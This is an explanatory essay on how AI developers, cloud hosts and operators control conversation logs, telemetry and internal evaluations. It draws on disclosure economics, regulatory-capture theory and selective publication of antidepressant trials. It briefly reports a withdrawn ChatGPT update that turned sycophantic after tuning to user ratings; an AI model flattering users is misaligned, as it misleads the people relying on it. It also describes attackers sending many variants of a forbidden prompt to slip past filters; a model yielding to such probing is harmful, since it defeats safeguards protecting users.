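# Developers' Control of Usage Data and Behavioral Evidence About Deployed AI Models

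## Who holds which records of a deployed AI model

Companies that build and run AI models keep records of what users asked, what the models answered, how long people stayed and what went wrong. Users can see their own conversations, but researchers, journalists and governments mostly see what a company chooses to publish. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows facts that another party needs and cannot check. Some argue that this asymmetry gives AI companies an advantage in deciding whom AI serves. They compare it to regulatory capture, in which industry influence turns regulation away from the public interest, because regulators' reliance on company data has favored companies in other industries. With AI, several companies may each hold part of the records from a single conversation.

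### One question to a pharmacy's chatbot

Suppose a woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a pharmacy chain's chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for her. The chatbot warns her that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and suggests a different painkiller from the chain's own brand.

The chain is an operator, a business that builds a product (here, the chatbot) on a developer's model and sets the model's instructions in that product. The developer trained the model and decides how to change it. A third company, the cloud host, may run the model on its own computers and rent out access, as Amazon and Microsoft do.

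The chain's software added a page of instructions before the woman's question when it sent the question to the model. The chain might have instructed the model to be careful about drug interactions, to prefer the chain's own products, or both. She cannot read the instructions, so she cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model suggested the painkiller because it suits her or because the chain asked for it. But the instructions are part of each request, so any company that stores the full request also stores them.

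The simplest record is the conversation log, which stores the text of the exchange between the user and the model. If the model works as an agent, carrying out steps such as placing an order, the log also includes those actions. Telemetry consists of automatic measurements of use, such as session length and return visits. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists interaction logs, performance metrics and crash information among the data Google collects from its Gemini chatbot.

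Companies store two kinds of telemetry, ratings and safety-filter flags, on different terms. A rating is a user's judgment of an answer, usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Companies can collect a lot of text along with it. For example, when a Gemini user who has turned off chat saving sends feedback, Google also collects that user's chats from the last 24 hours. A safety-filter flag is a mark that an automated classifier puts on a conversation that may break the rules, often with a score.

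Other records concern the model more than the woman. In a live experiment, or A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a model and compares the results. The pharmacy might try one version that often sends people to a doctor and another that seldom does, then count how many users of each come back. An internal evaluation is a test the developer runs itself and may or may not publish, such as a set of medical questions whose answers physicians grade. If the advice put the woman in hospital, or nearly did, the logs and internal findings about her case would form an incident record.

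| Record | Developer | Cloud host | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation log | For a limited time on direct access; often nothing through a cloud host | Up to 30 days for some models | Whatever it chooses to save | Her own chats, as the screen shows them |
| Operator's hidden instructions | Inside any full requests it stores | Inside any full requests it stores | The full text | Nothing |
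| Telemetry | Traffic on its own services | Traffic on its cloud | Use of its own product | Next to nothing |
| Ratings | Those from its own apps | Usually none | Those from its own product | Her own |
| Safety-filter flags | Those from its own filters | Those from its abuse monitoring | Some, under newer contracts | Rarely any |
| Live-experiment results | Its own trials | Its own trials | Its own trials | Nothing, and usually no notice of the trial |
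| Internal evaluations | All of its own | What the developer shares | What the developer shares, plus its own tests | What the developer publishes |
| Incident records | Its own logs and findings | Its part of the logs | Its part of the logs, and any complaint | Her memory and screenshots |

### How long the records last

If the woman had asked ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly, the developer would also have been the operator and would have held nearly all the records. The basic retention periods are fairly short once a user deletes a chat or chooses not to save it. OpenAI keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it, and promises in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* to remove it within 30 days after that. It may keep a "temporary" chat, which never enters the user's history, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day period after deletion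 for the consumer versions of Claude. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit. If the Keep Activity setting is off, it holds new chats for 72 hours.

The exceptions matter more here, because companies keep some records after a user deletes a chat. Google keeps a chat for up to three years if human reviewers have read it, even if the user has since deleted it, and it keeps figures on how often someone uses Gemini until that person closes the account. Anthropic keeps a conversation for up to two years if its systems flag it as a violation, and keeps the classification scores for up to seven. It keeps anything attached to a rating for five years. Anthropic can therefore still have the scores five years after it deletes the conversation, and a user who has deleted her copy has no record with which to dispute them. Courts can extend these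 periods, as a judge did by ordering OpenAI to preserve chats in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times.

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some did not. The rules were hard to piece together, and OpenAI's were spread over at least six documents. According to Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Anthropic was the last major provider to start training on chats by default, in September 2025. If a Claude user agrees to training, Anthropic can keep de-identified chats for up to five years. Christakis also found that at two or more providers, clicking a thumbs icon once overrides a user's opt-out for that whole conversation, without warning.

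By default, OpenAI does not train on business customers' content, whether it comes from a company's ChatGPT workspace or through the API, which an operator's software uses to send requests to a model. It does keep abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic, normally for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. A customer can ask for zero data retention, a contract under which the developer processes a request and then keeps neither the prompt nor the response. OpenAI has to approve each such customer, and it still keeps, for manual review, images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Zero data retention applies only to content. OpenAI treats usage statistics, analytics and billing information as a separate category, system data, so it can measure how heavily an operator uses a model without keeping prompts or responses.

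In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic decided that checking each request individually no longer gave enough protection against misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. The pattern is visible only when the requests can be viewed together. Anthropic has therefore required at least 30 days' data retention for its most capable models since June 9, 2026. The list in Anthropic's *Covered Models* now includes Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, added on November 9.

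Banks and hospitals, among others, disliked this, and the companies have been looking for alternatives. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme, due to reach customers in phases from fall 2026, in which the monitoring data can be stored in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems scan the data and send any flags to the customer, whose staff handle them. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar scheme, Private Safety Processing, in which the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI sees only its category and severity. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* objected in August that nobody outside OpenAI could yet check the claim that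 its staff read none of the content. OpenAI now refers customers to a technical white paper, which is better than nothing but is still the company's description of its own system.

### Why "monopoly" is too strong a word

A cloud provider may hold evidence about a model that its developer lacks, and the terms on which developers get such evidence can change within months. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June 2026, anyone who wanted to use Fable 5 through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, had to let Amazon pass prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. For every earlier model on Bedrock, the data had stayed with Amazon. The sharing requirement no longer applies. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon itself keeps the Fable models' prompts and outputs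 for up to 30 days and may review them, and Anthropic receives none of them. For many other models on Bedrock, including the older Claude Opus 4.8, no content is kept.

Microsoft has a similar policy. It does not make customers' prompts and outputs from the OpenAI models it hosts available to OpenAI, and Microsoft employees do any human review of flagged material. Who holds the data can also differ between products on the same cloud. Amazon holds the data when a business uses Claude through Bedrock, but Anthropic holds it when the business uses a separate product called Claude Platform on AWS.

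Operators hold records that neither the host nor the developer has. The pharmacy chain knows what instructions it gave the model and what the woman bought afterwards. It may also know whether she called the pharmacist the next morning in worse condition. A business that uses ChatGPT can download its workspace's logs, but OpenAI keeps them available for only 30 days, so a business that wants a longer record from these logs has to save them itself.

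A company that releases a downloadable model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Others can then run the model on their own machines, and the company may never see a single conversation. If customers rent the model from a host instead, the host receives the prompts and outputs. Microsoft, for example, processes this data for the catalog models it runs this way and does not share it with the models' makers. King and colleagues left Nvidia and Databricks out of their comparison because these firms released downloadable models but did not run a consumer chatbot. They included Meta because it did both, which meant that Meta saw only part of its models' use.

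Operators' custody of records weakens the case against developers somewhat in business use, but hardly at all in consumer chatbots, where the developer is usually also the operator. By one estimate that King and colleagues cite, the six companies they studied had nearly 90% of the US market. A developer can also control records it doesn't hold. Amazon reviews Fable conversations because Anthropic, the model's provider, requires review as a condition of access, so Anthropic decides that a record must exist even where it gets no copy. Moving a log from a developer's servers to a bank's also makes it no easier for a patient, a journalist or a regulator to read, and privacy is a good part of the reason.

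### Information asymmetries in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, with nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. It treats the information gap between developers and policymakers as a separate problem from the gaps in the science. Even if researchers learned to predict and explain what models do, policymakers would still lack facts that developers have: the training data, the safety problems found during development and the results of internal evaluations. Developers keep much of this information undisclosed.

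Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold details of training data, such as intellectual property, competition and security, but add that withholding them can also hide bad practices, such as the use of unlicensed material. Outsiders cannot easily rebuild a model to check a developer's account, because training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public, so outsiders may be studying an outdated model.

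Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If they act early, on thin evidence, they may impose rules that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed in the meantime. Missing information makes both mistakes more likely.

This only partly supports the argument about usage data, because the three things developers are said to know all come from before release or from the developer's own tests, and do not include conversation logs. Elsewhere, however, Bengio and colleagues hold that judging a model's risk in practice requires looking at real deployments. They cite a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. They also describe information sharing between developers, deployers and infrastructure providers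 as fragmented, which fits the pharmacy case, where it may be that no single company could reconstruct what happened to the woman from start to finish.

### The argument in steps

With the records sorted out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Exclusive records: developers, operators and hosts hold records of how models behave in use, and outsiders cannot get most of them without a company's consent or a legal order.
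2. Better knowledge: these records let the companies learn things about a model that outsiders cannot reliably find out by other means, such as how often it gives bad medical advice and to whom.
3. Control over what others learn: the companies choose which findings to release. They can practice selective disclosure, publishing true findings while withholding others, so that the whole misleads.
4. Greater influence: people change and judge models on the evidence they have, so the party that controls the evidence gains a larger say in both, and with it a larger say in whom the model serves.

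Developing a model doesn't guarantee that a company has records of its use, learns from them, or controls what others learn. A zero-retention contract deliberately prevents a developer from keeping logs it could study. A company that does keep millions of logs can still avoid investigating questions whose answers might be awkward. It has less control over what others learn if users give copies of their chats to researchers or a court orders it to produce its files.

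The argument's most contestable step is probably the one from control of the evidence to influence. A developer decides how to change its model because it owns the model, and it would still decide if every log were public. The argument adds something only if control of the evidence gives the developer power beyond what ownership gives it, most plausibly over people who might otherwise object, such as users with complaints, critics and regulators.

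## Why holding the evidence gives a party influence

Economists have studied since about 1980 what a party gains by holding evidence that others lack. They first concluded that it gains almost nothing. If everyone knows that a seller has proof of a product's quality, and the seller cannot lie, the seller does not benefit from withholding the proof. Holding evidence benefits a party only when these conditions fail, and they fail in several ways for AI companies' records.

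### Why silence should count against a seller

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds anything from 0 to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many. By law, the seller may stay silent but may not lie. Suppose the seller says the box contains at least six apples. If it held seven, the seller could have said "at least seven" and charged more, so a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.

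Economists call this process unraveling. The seller with the best product discloses its quality to avoid being taken for average. That lowers the average quality of the sellers who stay silent, so the next best has a reason to disclose too, and so on down to the worst. Grossman showed that the result holds even for a monopolist whose customers never return or talk to one another, where one would expect the most deception.

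Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved much the same thing for a "persuasion game", in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, selects the data that a buyer or regulator sees. In the proof, a seller can always disclose everything, so it withholds data only if buyers will rate the product at least as highly as they would with full information. But rational buyers are right on average, so if they never rate a product lower than they would with full information, they can't rate any product higher either.

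On this reasoning, if everyone knew that a developer had measured how often its model gives dangerous drug advice, the developer would have to publish the figure, or customers would assume the worst.

Grossman and Milgrom both stated the conditions their results depend on. One is that disclosure costs the seller almost nothing. Conversation logs don't meet this condition because they are full of users' private affairs, which gives a company a respectable reason to withhold raw logs, though a weaker one to withhold statistics drawn from them. Another condition is that buyers know what to ask. Grossman's counterexample is a house, which can have so many defects that no buyer could list them all. In that case, a law requiring sellers to reveal the defects they know of seems to help. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject is like the house in this respect. But Grossman distrusted broad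 disclosure laws, because a firm that fears lawsuits may bury the important facts under irrelevant ones.

Milgrom added the case of a buyer who can take in only some of the results. The seller shows the best ones, and a skeptical buyer assumes that every missing result is no better than the worst one shown. For example, if a developer runs ten tests with scores spread evenly from 0.09 to 0.91, the average is 0.5, but the best three average 0.82 and the lowest of them is 0.73. A reader who knows there were ten tests can guess that the other seven scores lie between 0 and 0.73 and average about 0.36, which brings the overall estimate back to 0.5. This correction is impossible without knowing how many tests there were. Milgrom mentioned the problem of a seller whose number of results nobody can verify, called it promising, and left it for others.

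Grossman also proposed a remedy for qualities that are hard to prove. A carmaker can't easily demonstrate that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers can treat a partial warranty as a bad sign. This works only if both sides can observe the failure afterwards. If the woman with high blood pressure went to hospital after taking the pharmacy chatbot's advice, both sides could confirm the admission. It is much harder to establish whether the advice caused it, and the companies hold the full log.

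### When outsiders cannot tell whether evidence exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without helping competitors. His answer, as Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012) restate it in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, is that investors cannot tell a manager who has no information from one who is withholding it. Companies with bad news can therefore stay silent, because their silence might only mean that the manager has nothing to disclose.

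A small example shows how much a company can hide. Suppose a model's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. There is a probability *p* that the company has measured it. Outsiders know *p*, but not whether the company has a measurement. A company with a result can publish it truthfully or stay silent, and a company without one cannot prove that it has none. Every company wants outsiders' estimate of its model's quality to be as high as possible.

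Companies will publish good results and hide bad ones, so there must be a threshold, *t*, below which they stay silent. A company whose result is exactly *t* is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If it publishes, outsiders will estimate its result at *t*, so they must also estimate it at *t* if it stays silent.

What should outsiders think of a silent company? It belongs to one of two groups:

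- Companies that never measured. They make up 1 − *p* of all companies, and their average quality is 1/2.
- Companies that measured and got a result below *t*. They make up *p·t* of all companies, and their average quality is *t*/2.

The estimate for a silent company is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

*t* = [(1 − *p*)·1/2 + *p·t*·(*t*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *p·t*]

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting the terms gives

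*p·t*²/2 + (1 − *p*)·*t* − (1 − *p*)/2 = 0

which is a quadratic equation with one positive solution:

*t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

At *p* = 0.5, the square root is about 0.707, so *t* ≈ 0.707/1.707 ≈ 0.41. At *p* = 0.9, it is about 0.316, so *t* ≈ 0.24.

| Chance that the company measured (*p*) | Threshold (*t*) | Companies that stay silent | Companies that hide a result | Share of silent companies that are hiding one |
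|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 9% | 90% |

With *p* at 0.5, outsiders rate every silent company at 0.41. This is too low for those that never measured, whose average is 0.5, and too high for those hiding a result, whose average is 0.21. Outsiders are still right on average, which limits how far the theory supports the argument about AI companies. A company that doesn't yet know its result can expect a rating of 0.5 whether it plans to hide bad results or publish everything. Planning to hide bad results raises its rating when the result is bad but lowers it when there is no result to publish.

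The protection companies get from silence matters most when outsiders face a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a regulator restricts any model whose estimated quality is below 0.3. If half of companies measure quality and all of those publish their results, the regulator restricts 15% of models. If companies can stay silent, it restricts none, because it estimates the quality of a silent company's model at 0.41 and every published result is higher than that. If 90% of companies measure (*p* = 0.9) and can stay silent, that estimate falls to 0.24, so the regulator restricts every silent company's model, including those that nobody measured.

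### What a duty to measure would change

Suppose a law required every company to measure the quality of its model but not to publish the results. The chance *p* that a company has results would rise to 1, and the quality threshold for publishing them would fall to 0. The law could thus lead companies to publish voluntarily through unraveling, because outsiders would take silence as a sign of poor results.

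That depends on outsiders knowing about the measurement. In the example, companies decide whether to hide a result based on how outsiders will treat silence, which depends on what outsiders believe. If every company measured but outsiders still believed that only half did, they would still give a silent company 0.41, and 41% of companies would hide a result, about twice as many as before. The companies might use what they learned to improve their models, but the public would be no better informed about the bad ones.

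Partial compliance also does little to reduce the share of companies that hide a result. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that share climbs from 21% to a peak of 25%, then falls to 22%. Outsiders still gain something, because the results that stay hidden are worse ones and outsiders know to be more suspicious of silence. But a regulator that counted hidden results would see no progress until nearly everyone complied.

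For AI companies, *p* applies to a particular question, such as how often a model gets a dose wrong. A developer with a month of logs hasn't measured that until somebody analyzes them. Outsiders can tell from Anthropic's 30-day retention rule that logs exist, but not whether anyone has checked them for wrong doses. If a law only requires companies to keep logs, they can therefore still use the excuse "we never looked into it." They lose that excuse for any measurement the law specifically requires.

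Dye also treated *p* as fixed, whereas a company can decide what to investigate. If it expects pressure to publish whatever it finds, it may prefer not to look. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski let managers choose their chance of learning the company's value. They conclude that managers with the least precise forecasts disclose most often, and that this only partly offsets investors' distrust. So a company that publishes often doesn't necessarily know its product well.

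Punishing companies that hide results can lead them to hide more. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studied a seller who may have to pay buyers a multiple of the amount they overpaid if an investigator later discovers a withheld estimate. Over a wide range of cases, a larger multiple makes the seller disclose less often. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product whose seller discloses nothing, which makes withholding more attractive. As long as the expected penalty is smaller than the overpayment, the seller still gains by hiding bad news. A fine paid to the state would not raise the price in this way, since buyers would get none of it.

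Outsiders can also learn whether a result exists without learning what it is. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, the more likely investors are to know whether a firm has information, the worse that information must be for the firm to withhold it. An employee who reveals only that a developer ran a test therefore puts pressure on the developer to publish the score. Bad news from elsewhere can have a similar effect. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describe managers who stay quiet until investors hear bad news from another source, and then release figures that are less bad than investors feared. The release also reveals that the managers had the figures all along. If outside researchers reported that a model gave wrong drug advice 10% of the time, and the developer answered the next day with an internal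 figure of 4%, its customers could reasonably ask how long it had known.

### When rivals supply the missing facts

The calculation so far assumes that outsiders are suspicious of silence and correctly work out what it implies, but many people do neither. If outsiders instead treated a silent company as average, at 0.5, every company with a result below 0.5 would hide it. At *p* = 0.9, 45% of companies would hide their results, compared with 22% when outsiders are skeptical.

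Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition among informants can replace skepticism. They found that a decision-maker who knows what information exists and what each party wants may not need competition, because skepticism is enough to make the parties disclose everything. A naive decision-maker needs informants with sufficiently opposed interests, as in a courtroom, so that whenever a one-sided report would lead to a wrong decision, someone who would lose from that decision can supply the missing fact. Competition between informants who want the same decision does not help, since they would all leave out the same fact.

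AI companies' custody of records matters most here, because a rival can correct a claim only if it has the facts. Anyone who can use a model can test it on medical questions, so a competitor or critic can correct a developer that overstates how well its model answers them. But a competitor has only its own logs, so it cannot correct a claim about what happened in a million of another developer's conversations. Competing developers can still put pressure on each other in the way Grossman described, if one publishes a figure and its customers start asking the others for theirs. But if they all measured something embarrassing, such as how often users come to depend on a chatbot, they might all prefer to say nothing.

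Operators hold some of the records themselves, so they are better placed than parties without records to challenge a developer's account of how its model behaves. A pharmacy chain, for example, can check a developer's claims about drug advice against the logs of its own customers' conversations. It is likely to do this if it wants a lower price or a better model, but less likely if the same logs show that it told the model to promote the chain's own brand.

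### Capture through an agency's silence

A government could try to stop depending on company data by setting up an expert agency to investigate for itself. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988 working paper, published 1991), Laffont and Tirole analyzed how this can go wrong. Earlier theories of regulatory capture held that an industry wins because each of its few members has far more at stake than each of the many consumers. Laffont and Tirole added that the agency can sell its silence only because it knows something that Congress doesn't.

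The model has a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm is a monopoly that knows whether its costs are low or high. Congress pays those costs plus a fee but cannot tell how efficient the firm could be, so a low-cost firm can pose as a high-cost one and keep the difference. The agency investigates and, with some probability, obtains hard evidence of the firm's true costs. Otherwise it learns nothing. It cannot forge evidence, but it can falsely claim that it found none. Companies in Dye's example have the same excuse, and it is just as hard for Congress to tell whether the claim is true.

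If the agency finds that the firm is efficient, the firm would like it to keep that secret. Outright bribes are rare, so Laffont and Tirole point to subtler favors, such as future jobs for officials and an industry that doesn't criticize the agency in public. Such favors can cost the firm more than they are worth to officials. If the firm has to spend $2 to give officials something they value at $1, a secret worth $10 million to the firm can bring them at most $5 million. Congress can outbid the firm by offering the agency a larger reward for reporting the evidence. It can also make the secret less valuable by reimbursing more of the firm's costs, so that an efficient firm gains less by posing as an inefficient one, but the firm then has less reason to cut its costs. Laffont and Tirole therefore expect much of the damage from capture to come from the rules that governments adopt to prevent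 it, even when nobody is bribed.

They also found that an interest group has more power when it wants inefficient regulation, by which they mean regulation that leaves Congress less informed about the industry. The group willing to pay most therefore doesn't always have the most influence. This is because the agency can only offer to withhold evidence. A group that would benefit from the evidence coming out has nothing to buy, because Congress wants the agency to report it anyway.

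Government testing institutes and outside auditors could be in the position of the agency in Laffont and Tirole's theory if they see a developer's internal results while the legislature sees only their reports. The theory would then apply in its usual form, to a real agency that could receive real favors. But Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency can find the evidence. An AI regulator that sees only what a developer hands over depends on that developer even without favors, as regulators in several older industries have. Laffont and Tirole also assume that Congress itself wants the best for society, which they admit is an oversimplification.

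### One agent with several principals

A party can use evidence to affect what outsiders believe, by disclosing it, and to reward the behavior it wants. Economists call someone who wants a job done the principal and the one who does it the agent. The principal usually can't see the agent's effort, so has to pay according to results, which also depend on luck.

Milgrom gives an example based on Holmström (1979), *Moral Hazard and Observability*, in which a venture's profit is the agent's effort (from 0 to 0.9) plus luck (0 or 1 with equal chance). A profit of 1.0 looks excellent but can only come from good luck and no effort, while a profit of 0.1 looks poor but must come from bad luck and an effort of 0.1. A principal who understands this should pay the agent more for the lower profit. In Holmström's general result, pay should rise after results that greater effort makes more likely, and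 the principal can gain from any further signal that adds information about effort, even an imprecise one. The basic reason to have records of behavior is that someone who sees only the outcome may reward luck.

Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, studied several principals who each offer incentives to the same agent without coordinating. The agent responds to the sum of the offers, and the result is often worse for the principals as a group than what they would have chosen together. In their analysis, the principals see the same results and can reward them. When one principal sees much more than the others, it has an advantage in influencing the agent.

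An insurance broker, for example, might have ten hours to divide between selling an insurer's policies and comparing policies for a customer. The insurer sees every sale and pays commission worth $60 for each hour of selling. The customer would pay $80 for each hour of comparing, but she can't see whether the broker compared anything, so the broker could bill her for hours he didn't work. The broker therefore spends all ten hours selling, even though the customer values his time more. If she could read a reliable record of his work, she could outbid the insurer.

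*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) shows why this problem can get worse as measurement improves. When an agent divides its effort among several tasks and a principal can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. Schools that pay teachers for test scores may get less teaching of anything the tests leave out. Sometimes the best contract is a flat salary with no reward for measured results.

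A chatbot's telemetry has the same bias. A developer can count return visits and thumbs-up ratings within hours, while the effect of a piece of medical advice may appear weeks later, in a clinic that doesn't report to the developer. If the developer tunes its model to the quick measures, it can end up with a model it didn't want either, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic ChatGPT update it withdrew in 2025. Holding the evidence therefore lets a developer steer its model, but only by what it has measured.

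### Which steps are analogy

The disclosure theories apply most directly to a developer selling to operators, because the developer has test results, the operator pays a price, and anti-fraud laws discourage lying. The theories apply more loosely to the public, which pays no price and has no single estimate of a model's quality. A single number between 0 and 1 is also a crude measure of how a model treats millions of people who want different things. The threshold of 0.41 illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for any real company.

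Treating the AI model as the agent, with the developer, operator and user as its principals, is an analogy, since the model earns no wages, signs no contract and can't quit. In AI training, a "reward" is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights, and the developer decides what produces that number. A user who clicks thumbs-down sends the developer information but doesn't set the model's incentives, because the developer decides how much her feedback counts. The pharmacy chain has more control because it writes instructions that the model usually follows, but it can't retrain a model it only rents.

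In a more literal version, the developer is the agent. It is a firm that wants money and a good reputation, and operators, users and governments all try to influence it. An operator can switch to another developer, a user can cancel a subscription, and a legislature can pass a law, all without owning the model. But each can reward good behavior only if it can tell good behavior from bad. A user who cancels after one wrong answer may be leaving the most careful developer on the market, just as a principal can punish an agent for bad luck.

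Owning a model lets a developer change it, and controlling the evidence also gives the developer influence over how others respond to those changes. If every log were public, the developer would make changes knowing that its customers and regulators could respond to what the model did. When only the developer has the logs, they respond to its reputation, their own few experiences and whatever it publishes. The advantage is smaller where outsiders are skeptical and know which measurements exist, or where someone with opposed interests holds a copy of the records.

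## How regulators in other industries came to rely on company data

Regulators seldom produce their own evidence about the products they oversee. Drug companies run trials of their own drugs, and aircraft makers test their own aircraft. Repeating that work would cost more than most agencies can spend, so they judge a company largely on what it measured and chose to report. This dependence played little part in the first economic theory of regulatory capture.

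### Stigler's theory of regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for that industry's benefit. He wrote that an industry wants four things from the state: money, limits on new competitors, action against substitute products, and fixed prices. Money is often the least attractive, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. Quotas on imported oil, for example, cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though the industry would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash.

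Stigler's main test used the weight limits that US states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railroads mostly hauled goods over long distances and so faced little competition from trucks.

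Stigler's account doesn't require the regulator to be ignorant. The facts about the oil quotas weren't secret, but voters lacked information. They would reject the quotas in a direct and informed vote, but they can't practically study and vote on every such question.

In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now identify it with the idea. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought the same theory explained them.

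Laffont and Tirole later gave information a larger role by modeling an agency that can be paid to stay silent about what it knows. Companies can also profit from information without winning over the agency, by withholding data from it, flooding it with data, or doing its measuring for it.

### Flooding an agency with information

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, used the term "information capture" for the control a party gains by supplying too much information. US agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and nothing limits how long or technical the comments can be. A company with enough engineers and lawyers can keep sending material and threaten to sue if the agency overlooks a point. Public interest groups lack the resources to read it all, so they drop out, and the agency is left with one side's version. This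 can happen even if officials are determined to resist and the company isn't trying to manipulate anyone.

The evidence comes mostly from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In a preliminary study of its rules on toxic air pollutants, Wagner and two coauthors counted the contacts the agency recorded before it published each proposal. The agency averaged 153 contacts per rule with industry, 9 with state and local regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry then submitted more than 76% of the formal comments. Between the proposal and the final rule, the agency made an average of more than ten changes that weakened the rule and two that strengthened it.

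Those counts don't show that the changes were wrong, since a factory's engineers may well have found real mistakes. Wagner also limits the argument to technical rules that the public hardly notices. When a rule makes the news, groups on several sides take part, and each has a reason to keep its case short and clear.

AI developers could also overwhelm a regulator with data. If an agency asked how often a model recommends a wrong dose, the developer might hand over a million raw conversations and leave the agency to work out the answer.

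Later writers use "information capture" more broadly. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief on AI regulation, applies it both to overwhelming a regulator with information and to showing it only selected evidence. An overwhelmed regulator needs staff and software to sort the material, while one shown only selected evidence needs the power to demand more.

A company that does the measuring has a different advantage, because it decides what evidence exists. It can also shape the rule before anyone else is involved. Wagner quotes a corporate official who led a nine-month effort to draft a regulation and its preamble. The 300-page document contained a lot of technical data, and the official gave it to the EPA before the agency had really begun its own process.

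### Antidepressant trials and the regulator's files

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must report the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctors, however, read about the drug in journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, to any matching journal articles.

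The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that made the results look positive, and only 3 were published with results that largely matched the FDA's judgment. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) looked successful, while the FDA had judged only 38 of all 74 (51%) positive. The published articles also made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the FDA's data did, and one drug 69% more effective.

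Even a careful reader could not have recognized some of the 11 misleading articles as misleading without the FDA's review. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, which covers a larger set of 105 depression trials, describes how articles made negative trials look positive by leaving out unfavorable outcomes or presenting a secondary outcome as if it had always been the main one.

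The companies may not deserve all the blame. Turner and colleagues could not determine whether sponsors never submitted the missing trials or journals rejected them. But each company knew about its own failed trials and could have released the results some other way.

The gap came to light because the government held a complete set of records and outsiders could get most of it. Drug companies must register in advance the trials they intend to use for approval, so the FDA knows how many there were. Milgrom's skeptical buyer needed that number to correct for missing results. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, a 2008 analysis of six of the drugs, researchers requested the FDA's files under the Freedom of Information Act. The reply did not include the average improvement in nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found the figures for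 four of them on a drug company's website.

A 2005 requirement to register trials publicly and a 2007 law requiring companies to report results now cover this gap. Both came before the 2008 study, but too late for the trials in it. In a follow-up under the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. By their count, the share of negative trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' benefit had halved. The rules probably helped, but a comparison of older and newer drugs can't prove it, and the newer group had only 15 negative trials. Five of those tested one drug, vilazodone. None of the five had a public registry number or was published, while both of the drug's successful trials were published.

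### Boeing's work for its own regulator

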